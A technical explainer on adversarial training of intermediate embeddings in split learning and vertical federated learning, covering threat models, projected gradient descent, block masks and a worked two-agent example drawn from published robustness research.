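# Adversarial training on intermediate representations in split and distributed learning

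## Divided neural networks and adversarial training: the background

Split learning and related methods train and run one neural network on several machines. A network is a sequence of layers, so the machines that hold the data can run the first layers and another machine can run the rest. Engineers usually divide a network this way because the data belong to different owners, and privacy law, commercial caution or a slow connection keeps the data where they are. The machines that hold the data send the other machine the output of a middle layer, a list of numbers that researchers call an embedding.

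Whoever controls one of the data-holding machines can send a false embedding, which may make the final prediction wrong. One response is adversarial training on embeddings, in which an algorithm searches for the most damaging changes to the embeddings and the receiving layers learn to predict correctly despite them. Researchers first used adversarial training on image pixels. How well it works on a middle layer depends partly on how the machines divide the work.

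Papers use different names for the same parts. An agent (also called a "client" or "passive party") is a machine or organisation that holds part of the data and runs the first layers of the network. Its share of the network is the feature extractor, or "bottom model". The server (also called a "fusion center" or "active party") receives the embeddings from all the agents and makes the prediction. Its share of the network is the head, or "top model".

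### Dividing the network

In split learning, one agent runs a network's first layers and a server runs the rest. Gupta and Raskar (2018) introduced the original algorithm in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*. They showed that it produces the same network as ordinary training on one machine if the initial weights and the order of the data match, because splitting the layers doesn't change the function they compute and the chain rule lets the backward pass be split at the same point. Several data owners can take turns training, each fetching the latest weights before it starts. The basic version sends the labels to the server. Gupta and Raskar also described a variant in which the agent runs the last layers too, so that the labels stay private. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) call this layout U-shaped in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*.

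In vertical federated learning (VFL), several agents contribute to the same prediction using different features of the same samples, such as a bank's and a retailer's data on one customer. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang et al., 2022) cites Webank, a Chinese bank that works with an invoice agency on risk models for business customers. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurer that predicts an applicant's risk by joining embeddings of their records, supplied by a maker of wearable devices and a healthcare centre. Hospitals can also hold different kinds of data on the same patients, and *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish et al., 2018) proposes a split-learning layout for them. VFL and split learning overlap a good deal. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas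 and Fodor, 2026) treats split learning as the extreme case of a vertical partition, in which one agent holds all the features.

The extreme case of one agent per sample is harder to defend because a compromised agent controls everything the head receives. If there are five agents, a compromised one controls about a fifth of the input, and the other four parts remain uncorrupted.

VFL differs from the better-known horizontal federated learning, in which phones or hospitals hold the same features for different people. Participants in horizontal learning exchange model parameters, and each can then make predictions alone. In VFL they exchange embeddings, and every agent must take part in every prediction. Horizontal systems can defend themselves with robust averages of the participants' updates, because the updates all apply to the same parameters. VFL embeddings represent different features,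 so a median of a heart-rate embedding and an invoice embedding would be meaningless, and Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *CoPur*, rule those methods out for this setting. Their example is a music app that combines embeddings from the sensors of a phone and a watch. One owner controls all of those sensors and can protect them during training, so the system is exposed at prediction time. An outside company in a VFL arrangement could misbehave during both training and prediction.

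Vehicles that share what they perceive divide the work in much the same way. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* by Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), each vehicle turns its laser scan into a feature map, a grid of activations seen from above, and broadcasts it. Each receiving vehicle shifts the incoming maps into its own coordinates, merges them and detects objects. There is no permanent server, since each vehicle acts as the server for itself and as an agent for the others. Sending raw scans instead would take too much bandwidth, and *SimBEV2X* (2026) describes sending finished detections as less accurate than sharing features. Sharing features requires all vehicles to use the same extractor, because maps from different extractors do not match and accuracy falls sharply. Even so, the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) counts feature sharing among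 the mainstream approaches.

### One training step

Suppose there are M agents. Agent i holds the data x_i and runs the feature extractor f_i, with parameters θ_i. Its embedding is

h_i = f_i(x_i; θ_i)

and the server stacks the embeddings into one long vector,

h = [h_1; h_2; ...; h_M].

Agent i's block is the part of h that comes from that agent. If three agents send 64 numbers each, h has 192 entries, and the second agent's block is entries 65 to 128. The head g, with parameters θ_0, turns h into a prediction, ŷ = g(h; θ_0). Stacking the blocks is the common choice, though *VMask* (2025) notes that a server may also add the embeddings. With addition, each agent can still move the sum to any value, but the head can no longer separate the agents' contributions.

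Before training, the agents match their records, usually with a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the identifiers they have in common. One step of training, following the general procedure in Liu, Kang and colleagues, then goes like this:

1. The server picks a small batch of samples and tells the agents which ones.
2. Each agent computes h_i from its own data and sends it to the server.
3. The server assembles h, computes ŷ, and compares it with the true label y to get the loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.
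4. The server works backwards through the head. It updates θ_0 with the gradient ∂L/∂θ_0, then carries the computation one stage further to get ∂L/∂h_i for each block, and sends each agent the gradient for its own block.
5. Each agent multiplies what it received by ∂h_i/∂θ_i, which it can compute locally, and updates its extractor.

The agents send embeddings to the party that holds the head, which returns gradients of the same size, and both sides update their weights. *LightSplit* (2026) reports traffic of one d-dimensional activation and one d-dimensional gradient per agent per batch, where d is the width of the layer at the cut. The agents send no raw data and never need to see the head.

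The gradient ∂L/∂h_i in step 4 gives the direction in which agent i's block would have to move to raise the loss fastest. In an ordinary step, the agent uses it to lower the loss. The same gradient is useful to an attacker and to anyone training a defence, and the server already computes it during ordinary training.

Liu, Kang and colleagues distinguish VFL systems with a trainable head from those in which the server only applies a fixed function, such as a sigmoid, to the inputs it receives. A fixed function has no parameters, so adversarial training cannot change anything on the server's side. For systems with a trainable head, *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) concludes from experiments and theory that the extractors mainly extract features while the head maps them to labels.

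### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

Training against deliberate perturbations began with image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too small to see could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily, and named such inputs "adversarial examples". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a fast way to make them, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. They also trained a digit classifier on these examples, which lowered its test error. The weakness persists, and is the subject of a recent theoretical paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

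Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work builds on. They begin by fixing a set S of allowed perturbations. In their experiments S contains every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε, the radius. Training then aims at

min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

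The inner problem is an attack that finds, for each image x with label y, the perturbation δ in the allowed set S that maximizes the loss L. The outer problem is training, which chooses the network's parameters θ to minimize the average over the data, E, of these worst-case losses. If the worst-case loss is small for an image, no perturbation in S can fool the network on it. The objective does not cover perturbations outside S.

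Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the allowed set around x and repeats

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x^t, y)) ).

Each round moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the result to the nearest point in the allowed set, which for this S means clipping any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The procedure is called "descent" because increasing L is the same as decreasing −L. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the experiments used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. Without clipping, these steps could move a pixel 0.4 from where it began, which is more than the radius allows.

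PGD might stop at a poor local maximum, in which case training would prepare the network only for weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. Gradient methods are therefore unlikely to find a much worse perturbation, though one may still exist. Training on the worst point found might also fail to lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that it does lower this loss for smooth functions, but the theorem does not strictly apply here because networks with standard activation functions are not smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. The evidence that the method works is instead that the loss fell steadily during training.

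PGD training produced strong results on digits and middling results on photographs. An ordinarily trained MNIST network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under the one-step attack. After PGD training, the network had a clean accuracy (on unperturbed images) of 98.8% and a robust accuracy (on images perturbed by a stated attack) of 89.3% against the strongest version of PGD tested. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, clean accuracy was 87.3% and robust accuracy was 45.8% at a radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images, about eight points higher than with PGD training.

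Some of their other findings are relevant to any later use of the method. Training against the one-step attack at large radii gave no protection from PGD, because the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that one step produces. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every input. On MNIST, robust accuracy stayed high up to the radius used in training and dropped sharply soon after it.

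### A second meaning of "adversarial training"

In work on split learning and VFL, "adversarial training" often refers to a privacy defence. The adversary is a simulated eavesdropper, usually a decoder network that tries to reconstruct an agent's raw data from its embeddings. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Partitioned Attributes* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) trains each extractor to keep the task loss low while making the best available decoder fail, and reports that leakage falls to about halfway between no defence and random guessing. *From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with a diffusion model as the decoder. An earlier paper, *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), trained an encoder against an adversary that predicts a sensitive attribute. These methods treat the agent as honest and the recipient of its embeddings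 as the possible attacker. Training against perturbations instead treats the agent as the possible attacker, and an extractor that hides its inputs well gives the head no particular protection against a false embedding.

### Why embeddings need a defence of their own

The min-max objective can be applied to embeddings by replacing the input x with the embedding h. Training the whole network on altered raw images instead covers only the embeddings that the feature extractor can produce from some valid image. A compromised agent can bypass the extractor and send embeddings that no valid image would produce.

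The server also cannot check what data an embedding came from. Someone who distrusts an image classifier can look at the picture, but in a divided network the raw data stay with the agent by design. Liu, Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore change an embedding by a very large amount before sending it. Inspecting the embedding helps little, since a human cannot interpret it. Removing a suspect agent is also a poor remedy because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, a VFL system needs all its parties at prediction time, and removing one typically means rebuilding the whole system.

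There is no outside standard for what a correct embedding looks like. Tu and colleagues note that training never supervises the middle layer directly. Two networks with the same architecture, data and training schedule can end up with quite different embeddings, and shuffling the channels of a feature map changes all its numbers without losing any information. An embedding can therefore be "close to the original" only relative to one particular trained network, whereas people can agree by looking whether a photograph is close to the original.

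Pixels also have a natural range, which limits both the changes an attacker can make and the size of change worth defending against. Mądry and colleagues note that when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each one by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, leaving a classifier nothing to distinguish. Embeddings generally have no such range. An extractor may end in a function that keeps its outputs between −1 and 1, but a dishonest agent can still send values outside that range unless the server enforces it.

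The scale of an embedding is also arbitrary. Multiplying an extractor's outputs by ten and dividing the matching weights in the head's first layer by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but a perturbation of size 0.3 to the embedding then has a tenth of its former effect. A radius copied from the image literature is therefore no guide to how much protection it provides at a middle layer.

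## Deciding which perturbations to train against

Adversarial training on embeddings prepares the head only for the perturbations in the set S, so someone has to decide what goes into S before training starts. The decision rests on a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. Write δ = [δ_1; ...; δ_M] for a change to the stacked embedding h, and let A be the set of agents whose blocks the attacker controls. The allowed set is then

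S(A, ε) = { δ : δ_i = 0 for i outside A, and ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for i in A }

and training aims at

min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over |A| ≤ C of max over δ in S(A, ε) of L(g(h + δ; θ), y) ],

where C is the largest number of agents that the attacker can control at once. The threat model has to supply C (or A itself, if the exposed agents are known), the radius ε and the norm. The formula also takes for granted that h and y are honest until the attacker adds δ, which is false if the attack starts during training. The attacker's knowledge does not appear in the formula at all, although it determines how much of S a real attacker can exploit.

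### Who alters the embedding

The attacker may alter messages between an agent and the server, or may control the agent itself. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) studies the first case, in which the attacker changes the embedding as it travels over the wireless link between a mobile device and a nearby server. Authenticating the messages would stop that attacker but not a compromised agent, which can authenticate its own false embeddings.

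A channel attacker and a compromised agent in VFL both add some δ to h before h reaches the head, so training can treat them alike except for which blocks they can perturb. On a link between two machines, the channel attacker controls the whole embedding, while the compromised agent controls one fixed block.

A compromised agent may also alter its raw data and then run its extractor normally, as in the attack Liu and Jiang describe in *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2025). The agent could have sent the resulting embedding directly, so training on embeddings covers this case too, provided ε is at least as large as the shift the altered data cause in the embedding. That shift has to be measured, because a small change to the pixels can move an embedding a long way.

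The server can also be the attacker. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, consider the U-shaped layout, in which the server holds only the middle layers. After training, the server hands those layers to the agents, who assemble and deploy the complete network. By then the server has trained a substitute for the missing first layers, which it uses to compute harmful changes to raw images. In the experiments, ten agents trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with the first 2 layers on the agents' side, the next 15 on the server and the last 1 back with the agents. Accuracy without an attack was about 78%. It fell by 14 points when the server had only 128 unlabelled photographs of house numbers, and by 35 points when it had 4,096 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100, a related photo collection. Since the attacking server can't be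 trusted to run adversarial training, the agents would have to train the assembled network against altered images themselves.

### How many agents, and which ones

If the engineers know which agent is exposed, they can perturb only that agent's block, so the head can still rely on the others. Usually they don't know, and an attacker may be able to choose which agent to target. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a third party who can tamper with at most C channels but can switch channels between rounds. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each combination of C agents is one machine, and the payout is the share of predictions that the attack changes as intended.

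The experiments covered six datasets with 6 to 10 agents each, and the attacker corrupted two agents by default. Success rates ranged from 38% to 99% for targeted attacks and from 41% to 99% for untargeted ones. Corrupting the best combination of agents worked much better than corrupting the others, and the attacker learned which combination was best from the results of earlier rounds. This method still beat random choice with 28 agents and three corrupted channels, where there are 3,276 possible combinations.

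Perturbing one fixed block in training therefore leaves all the others open to attack. Picking a block at random for each sample removes most of this weakness, but it minimises the average loss over agents, whereas the objective above minimises the worst-case loss, which is what this kind of attacker looks for. One remedy would be to perturb sensitive blocks more often. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, rank the messages that an agent receives by summing the absolute values of the loss gradient for each. In almost all their tests, attacking the top-ranked messages did at least as much damage as attacking random ones. A server could compute the same ranking during training from the gradients it already has, though a gradient measures sensitivity only to small changes.

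C should be no larger than the threat requires. As C grows, the head has fewer honest blocks to rely on, and at C = M it has none. With two agents, even C = 1 is difficult. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* that if two parties' features disagree about the class and one party is lying, there is no way to tell from the data which one it is.

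An agent's share of the raw features doesn't reliably show whether a defender can ignore that agent. Qiu and colleagues found that their attacks weakened when the attacker held few features. But Liu and Jiang always gave the server's owner 50% of each image and divided the rest among the attacker and up to 32 honest agents. An attacker with 1.5% of the features still succeeded 85% of the time.

### What the attacker knows

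Perturbing embeddings is hard for an attacker who doesn't have the head's weights. To attack an image classifier without its weights, an attacker can train a similar network, compute a perturbation on it and hope that it transfers, since both networks accept the same pixels. But embeddings differ from one trained network to the next, so Zhang and colleagues ran their gradient-based attacks only with full access to the weights, judging that an outsider might have to train an impractical number of substitute networks.

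This protects against outsiders more than against agents. A compromised agent already has an extractor that was trained together with the head, so it lacks only the head and the other blocks. Attacks up to 2024 made up for these missing parts with generous assumptions. In the main version of the attack by Qiu and colleagues, the agent sees the server's confidence score for every class, and Yao and colleagues allow up to 2,000 queries per sample.

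Two attacks from 2025 need much less information. In *VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the agent sees only the predicted labels. It behaves honestly while it collects them, then uses them to train a stand-in for the whole system, built from its own extractor and a new head. On CIFAR-10 the stand-in reached 86% accuracy using a tenth of the test samples, and using all of them hardly improved it. Liu and Jiang's attack needs no queries. It uses the gradients that every agent receives during training, along with labelled images from a different source, such as product photographs when the real task uses webcam pictures. The attack succeeded on 96%, 94% and 89% of samples in three image collections, while two attacks from 2022, given the same limited information, succeeded on between 62% and 68%.

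These figures probably overstate the danger to a working VFL system. Liu and Jiang assume that the attacker's images include all the classes in the task, but Zhao and colleagues argue that an outside party in VFL often won't know the classes. Most of the experiments also create "agents" by cutting photographs into pieces. When Zhao and colleagues re-tested nine attacks that tamper with training, using a common set-up and data from separate sources, the results were erratic. Qiu and colleagues' method succeeded 96% of the time on one dataset and 8% on another.

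It would still be unwise to train on the assumption that the attacker has limited knowledge. The server has the head's exact gradients and all the blocks, so it can run PGD as a fully informed attacker would. Any perturbation a less informed attacker finds within the same radius also lies in S, so it cannot raise the loss above the maximum over S. The head may lose some clean accuracy by learning to resist perturbations that no attacker could have found in practice. That seems better than relying on secrecy, given that the 2025 attacks worked without much of the information that secrecy would withhold.

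### Two reasons for a size limit

People cannot judge an embedding by eye as they can a photograph, so a limit on perturbations to the embedding needs another justification. Researchers disagree about whether one exists.

Work on vehicles and other communicating machines chooses perturbations on the assumption that an attacker needs to avoid detection. Tu and colleagues limit the perturbation for this reason. Standen and colleagues give the attacker two goals, to do damage and to avoid notice, and they measure detectability by the size of the change, the number of altered messages and how often the attack occurs. Yao and colleagues base their limit on a simple anomaly detector that checks magnitudes.

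Work on sensors and VFL, such as *CoPur*, instead assumes that a compromised agent can send any numbers it likes. Qiu and colleagues let the attacker replace its block with an arbitrary vector. Optimised vectors succeeded nearly 99% of the time on bankruptcy records, advertising clicks and film reviews once the attacker held more than 30% of the features. They also tried a much cruder attack, multiplying an embedding from the desired class by ten, which worked when the attacker held more than half the features.

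Tan and colleagues tested such attacks against a server that checks its inputs. Their detector was an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild honest embeddings, which flags any embedding that it rebuilds badly. In one configuration, an earlier attack's success rate fell from 91% to 32%. In another, the success rate of the attack by Qiu and colleagues fell to zero, even though 10% of the test samples already belonged to the target class. A compromised agent can therefore send perturbations of any size unless the server rejects embeddings that look wrong, so an engineer who trains with a finite ε but installs no such check is assuming a limit that the attacker doesn't face.

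A server that checks incoming embeddings still can't confine an attacker to the ball of radius ε that PGD uses, because that ball is centred on the honest embedding h_i, which the server never receives. The server receives h_i + δ_i and can check only whether it looks like a normal embedding. An agent can therefore pass by sending a genuine embedding from a different sample. Qiu and colleagues call this a replay attack, and with half of each CIFAR-10 image it worked about 30% of the time. A replayed block has an ordinary magnitude but may be far from the h_i it replaces. Tan and colleagues' attacker works more systematically, estimating which embeddings the detector will accept and searching among them. With one architecture it succeeded 90% of the time, while earlier attacks reached at most 50%. A server can narrow the range of embeddings it accepts by checking whether the agents' blocks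 are consistent with one another, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but an attacker will still have some room within it.

The largest credible ε is therefore about the distance between an honest embedding and the furthest one that the detector would accept in its place. A head may not be able to tolerate perturbations this large without losing much of what the block contributes. Training with a smaller ε still helps against noise, careless attackers and anyone who can make only slight changes, but it doesn't protect against compromised agents in general.

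### Radius, depth and harm

Another problem with an absolute radius is that the scale of an embedding is arbitrary. Yao and colleagues avoid this by limiting each entry's change to β(ub − lb), where ub and lb are the largest and smallest values in the corrupted blocks for that sample, so the limit scales with the embedding. Their default β was 0.3, and on the dataset where they varied it, larger values barely increased the attack's success.

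Where engineers cut the network also matters. Zhang and colleagues applied PGD at several depths of standard image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified correctly. On ResNet152, attacks with a radius of 0.003 succeeded 88% of the time on the pixels, 66% after the first block of layers, 43% after the third and under 2% after the last. At a radius of 0.015, the success rate was above 98% everywhere except after the last block, where it was 7%. A late cut looks far safer on these figures, but it leaves the agent with most of the computation.

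They support the pattern with a proof. Let Y be the label, X the input and T the embedding, and let I(Y;T) be the mutual information between label and embedding, roughly how much the embedding reveals about the label. They define distortion as the information about Y that is lost between input and embedding, I(X;Y) − I(Y;T). An attack on the input turns X into X_adv and the embedding into T′. An attack on the embedding leaves X alone and produces T_adv. If both cause the same distortion, then

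I(X_adv;Y) − I(Y;T′) = I(X;Y) − I(Y;T_adv).

Altering the input cannot add information about the label, so I(X_adv;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). It follows that the attacked embedding, T_adv, keeps at least as much information about the label as T′, the embedding of an attacked input (I(Y;T′) ≤ I(Y;T_adv)). The same reasoning applies when comparing attacks on an earlier and a later layer. But the proof compares attacks that lose equal amounts of information, while the experiments compare attacks with equal numerical radii. If later layers have larger activations, a radius of 0.003 is a smaller relative change there, and some of their apparent safety comes from measuring the radius in absolute terms. It would therefore be risky to rely on this result to split a network late and skip adversarial training.

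The loss function is also part of the threat model, because changing an output is not always harmful. Standen and colleagues attacked teams of simulated agents that had learned to coordinate by exchanging messages. The attacker knew the whole system and could alter the messages reaching one agent at a time, by an L2 distance of at most 1. In the largest traffic game, where up to 20 vehicles must cross four junctions, the average reward without an attack was −28.2. One attack changed the victim's action every time it was used but lowered the reward only to −29.1. A separate comparison used two attacks that selected which messages to alter in the same way. The attack that pushed the victim towards any other action gave −31.1, and the one that favoured the actions the victim rated worst gave −169.8. Training against the first kind of perturbation might give little protection against the second.

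The same experiments show how much a robustness result can depend on the radius. The attack hurt teams using the RIAL protocol, which has only four possible messages, far less, and their reward in the same game never fell below −32.8. Each RIAL message is a pair of values, each 1 or −1, so two different messages are at least 2 apart, and the radius let the attacker move a message only half that distance. Swapping one of the four messages for another would exceed the radius, even though the new message would look entirely normal.

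### Attacks that begin during training

An agent that is dishonest during training can plant a backdoor, a hidden association between a trigger pattern and a chosen prediction. It adds the trigger to its embeddings for some training samples of the target class, the head learns the association, and the agent can later send the trigger to get that prediction. Qiu and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of 1% of the target class, which raised their attack's success on CIFAR-10, with half the features, from nearly 60% to over 90%. The adversarial training described here is not designed to prevent this. It perturbs the received embeddings on the assumption that they are honest. But a trigger already in them predicts the label correctly, so the outer minimisation trains the head to rely on it. PGD might happen to find a small trigger while perturbing samples of other classes, and the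 head might then partly unlearn it, but PGD cannot find a trigger larger than ε. If some agents cannot be trusted during training, that stage needs a separate defence.

### From threat model to training choice

| Threat model | What to train against |
|---|---|
| Someone on the only link makes small changes | The whole embedding, within ε |
| One known agent is exposed, and the server screens embeddings | That agent's block, with ε based on what the screening accepts |
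| One unknown agent is exposed, and the server screens embeddings | One randomly chosen block per sample, with ε set the same way |
| An attacker can corrupt up to C agents or channels and switch between them | C blocks at once, chosen at random or weighted towards sensitive ones |
| An agent alters only its raw data | Its block, with ε at least the measured shift in the embedding |
| An agent can send anything, and the server checks nothing | No finite ε is enough; the system needs a further defence |
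| The server is dishonest | Altered raw inputs, in training run by the agents |
| An agent is dishonest during training | Outside the scope of this method; use a defence against poisoning |

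## The training loop, step by step

Once the engineers have settled on a threat model, the server can run the adversarial part of training by itself, because it already has the embeddings, the labels and the head. It represents the attacker's reach with a mask m, a list of zeros and ones as long as h, with ones in the blocks that the simulated attacker controls. Training then aims at

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h + m ⊙ δ; θ), y) ],

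where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so δ has no effect outside the chosen blocks. The average E runs over the training samples and, if the server draws masks at random, over the masks too. In the simplest version, θ contains only the head's weights.

Much of what researchers know about this objective comes from text models. Words are discrete, so researchers perturb the vectors that represent them. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow proposed this in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) only to improve accuracy, since an attacker presumably can't reach a text classifier's embedding layer. In a divided network, a compromised agent can alter such vectors, so the same procedure becomes a defence. The text results help with choosing settings and avoiding pitfalls, but they are weak evidence of how much protection the method gives.

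### The algorithm

For each batch of samples, training goes like this:

1. The server receives the agents' blocks and stacks them into h.
2. It chooses a mask m for each sample, for instance by picking one agent at random.
3. It sets δ to a random point within the radius, with zeros outside the mask.
4. It computes the loss L(g(h + m ⊙ δ; θ), y) and the gradient of that loss with respect to the entries of δ inside the mask.
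5. It moves δ by a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each entry, it adds α wherever the gradient is positive and subtracts α wherever it is negative.
6. It projects δ back into the allowed set. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it clips each entry to the range from −ε to ε. Under an ℓ2 limit, which caps the length of the change, it multiplies any block longer than ε by ε/‖δ_i‖₂.
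7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until it has taken T steps.
8. It updates the head by gradient descent on L(g(h + m ⊙ δ; θ), y), using the true label y and treating δ as a constant.

Steps 4 to 7 involve only the head, so the server avoids repeated propagation across participants. *Accelerated Vertical Federated Adversarial Learning Through Decoupling Layer-Wise Dependencies* identifies this propagation as the main efficiency problem of adversarial training in VFL. This loop uses an untargeted attack. A targeted version changes step 4 so that δ lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label.

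The server treats δ as a constant in step 8 even though δ depends on the head's weights. Otherwise the server would have to differentiate through all T steps of the attack. Miyato and colleagues do the same, building each perturbation with a fixed copy of the current weights.

T steps of size α should be enough to cross most of the allowed set, since the random start may be on the wrong side. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, so an entry could move up to 14 in total. They saw no benefit in using several random starts per batch, because each sample gets a new start the next time it is used.

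Dropout, which switches off random units during training, interferes with the loop if the head switches off different units at every step, because each step then attacks a slightly different network. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2019) therefore keeps the same units off for all the steps on a batch.

Adding random noise takes much less computation than the search, but it has been less effective in experiments. Tu and colleagues found that uniform noise within their attack's radius had no impact on object detection. In text experiments by Miyato and colleagues, every adversarial method beat every random one. They explain that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If a linear head gives 64 entries weights of equal size w, moving every entry by ε in the worst direction changes the score by 64εw. Moving each entry by ε in a random direction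 typically changes it by only about 8εw, and half the time the change helps the model.

A useful check is whether the loss after step 7 exceeds the loss on the honest embedding. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) build this check into training with their single-step method. If the perturbed loss is lower, the step has probably overshot, so they divide ε by ten and try again.

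### An example with two agents

Suppose agent 1 sends h_1 = (1, 0) and agent 2 sends h_2 = (1, 0.5). The head is a single linear layer with weights w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (2, −1). It computes the score s = w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 and predicts the positive class if s is above zero. The true class is positive. Agent 1 contributes 1 and agent 2 contributes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the score is 2.5 and the head predicts correctly.

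Suppose agent 2 is compromised and can change each of its entries by up to ε. The most damaging change lowers the first entry, which has weight 2, and raises the second, which has weight −1. The score falls by 2ε + ε = 3ε. At ε = 0.5 the score is 1.0, so the prediction does not change. The prediction flips when ε exceeds about 0.83, and at ε = 1 the score is −0.5.

PGD uses the gradient to find this change. For a positive sample, the usual loss is L = log(1 + e^(−s)), and its gradient with respect to agent 2's block is −p·w_2, where p = 1/(1 + e^s) is the probability the head gives to the wrong class. At a score of 2.5, p is 0.076 and the gradient is (−0.152, 0.076), with signs (−1, +1). With a step size of 0.2, and starting from zero to keep the arithmetic simple, the first step gives δ_2 = (−0.2, 0.2). The block becomes (0.8, 0.7) and the score falls to 1.9.

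The second step brings the score to 1.3. The third would take δ_2 to (−0.6, 0.6), but with ε = 0.5 the projection returns it to (−0.5, 0.5). The block is now (0.5, 1), the score is 1.0, and the loss has risen from 0.08 to 0.31. Further steps change nothing. A single step of size 0.5 would have reached the same point, because the gradient of a linear head always has the same signs. In a head with several layers, the signs can change between steps, which is why the algorithm takes many small ones.

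The server then updates the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −p times the perturbed embedding, where p is 0.269 at a score of 1.0. With a learning rate of 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect visible, gradient descent adds 0.269 × (1, 0) to w_1 and 0.269 × (0.5, 1) to w_2. The new weights are w_1 = (1.27, 0) and w_2 = (2.13, −0.73). The score on the honest embeddings rises to 3.04, and agent 2 now needs an ε above 1.06 to flip the prediction.

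An ordinary update on the honest embeddings would have moved w_2 in the direction (1, 0.5) instead. That raises the first weight by more than it shrinks the second, so the sum of their absolute values, which agent 2 can exploit, goes up. Both updates raise the honest score, but the perturbed one lowers the sum from 3 to 2.87, which makes the head less sensitive to agent 2.

A larger radius shifts the head further towards agent 1. At ε = 1 the perturbed block is (0, 1.5), so the update leaves the weight on agent 2's first entry unchanged, although that entry is agent 2's best evidence. The weight on agent 1's first entry grows by 0.62, more than twice as much as at ε = 0.5.

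The same head gives different answers for other masks and norms:

| What the attacker can change | Fall in the score | Smallest ε that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's block, ℓ∞ | ε | 2.5 |
| Agent 2's block, ℓ∞ | 3ε | 0.83 |
| Both blocks, ℓ∞ | 4ε | 0.63 |
| Agent 2's block, ℓ2 | 2.24ε | 1.12 |
| Both blocks, a separate ℓ2 limit for each | 3.24ε | 0.77 |
| Both blocks, one ℓ2 limit for the whole vector | 2.45ε | 1.02 |

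### Which blocks to perturb

A mask of all ones gives whole-vector training, which suits an attacker on the only link between two machines. It also covers every attack on a single block within the same ε, but when only one agent is compromised, the simulated attacker is far stronger than the real one. If ten agents matter equally to a linear head, perturbing all of them does ten times the damage of perturbing one. The head is also never trained on examples in which nine honest blocks outweigh a false one, which is what it must learn to withstand a single compromised agent.

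Block-wise adversarial training trains this skill directly. *Supplemental Material for CoPur* describes a version that picks one block at random for each training sample and runs PGD on that block alone. The experiments compared it with whole-vector training on two datasets, one with four agents that each sent 60 numbers and one with ten agents that each sent 32. The task on the second dataset is to detect whether someone is sitting from phone and watch sensor data. Clean accuracy there was 83.5% with no defence, 84.9% after whole-vector training and 80.3% after block-wise training. Results varied by several points between runs, so they don't establish that either mask gives better clean accuracy. Both versions also omitted the projection step, so the results don't show how the masks compare at a fixed radius.

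With ten agents, choosing the agent at random perturbs each block in only a tenth of the samples. In the two-agent example, half of the samples would perturb agent 1's block, which can barely affect the prediction. A server with more computing power can run PGD once for each agent and train on the result with the highest loss. This follows the worst-case objective more closely but multiplies the inner loop's computation by the number of agents.

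If several agents might be compromised at once, the mask should cover as many blocks as the attacker could control. Tu and colleagues tested this with four vehicles that share feature maps, scoring object detection by average precision, where 100 is perfect. A model trained against one attacker scored 90.0 against one but 75.3 against three. Training against three attackers raised the score against three to 88.5 and lowered the score on clean data only slightly, from 90.1 to 89.6. Overestimating the number of attackers did much less harm than underestimating it, but this may not hold for a bank and a retailer, whose information would overlap less than that of vehicles looking at the same street.

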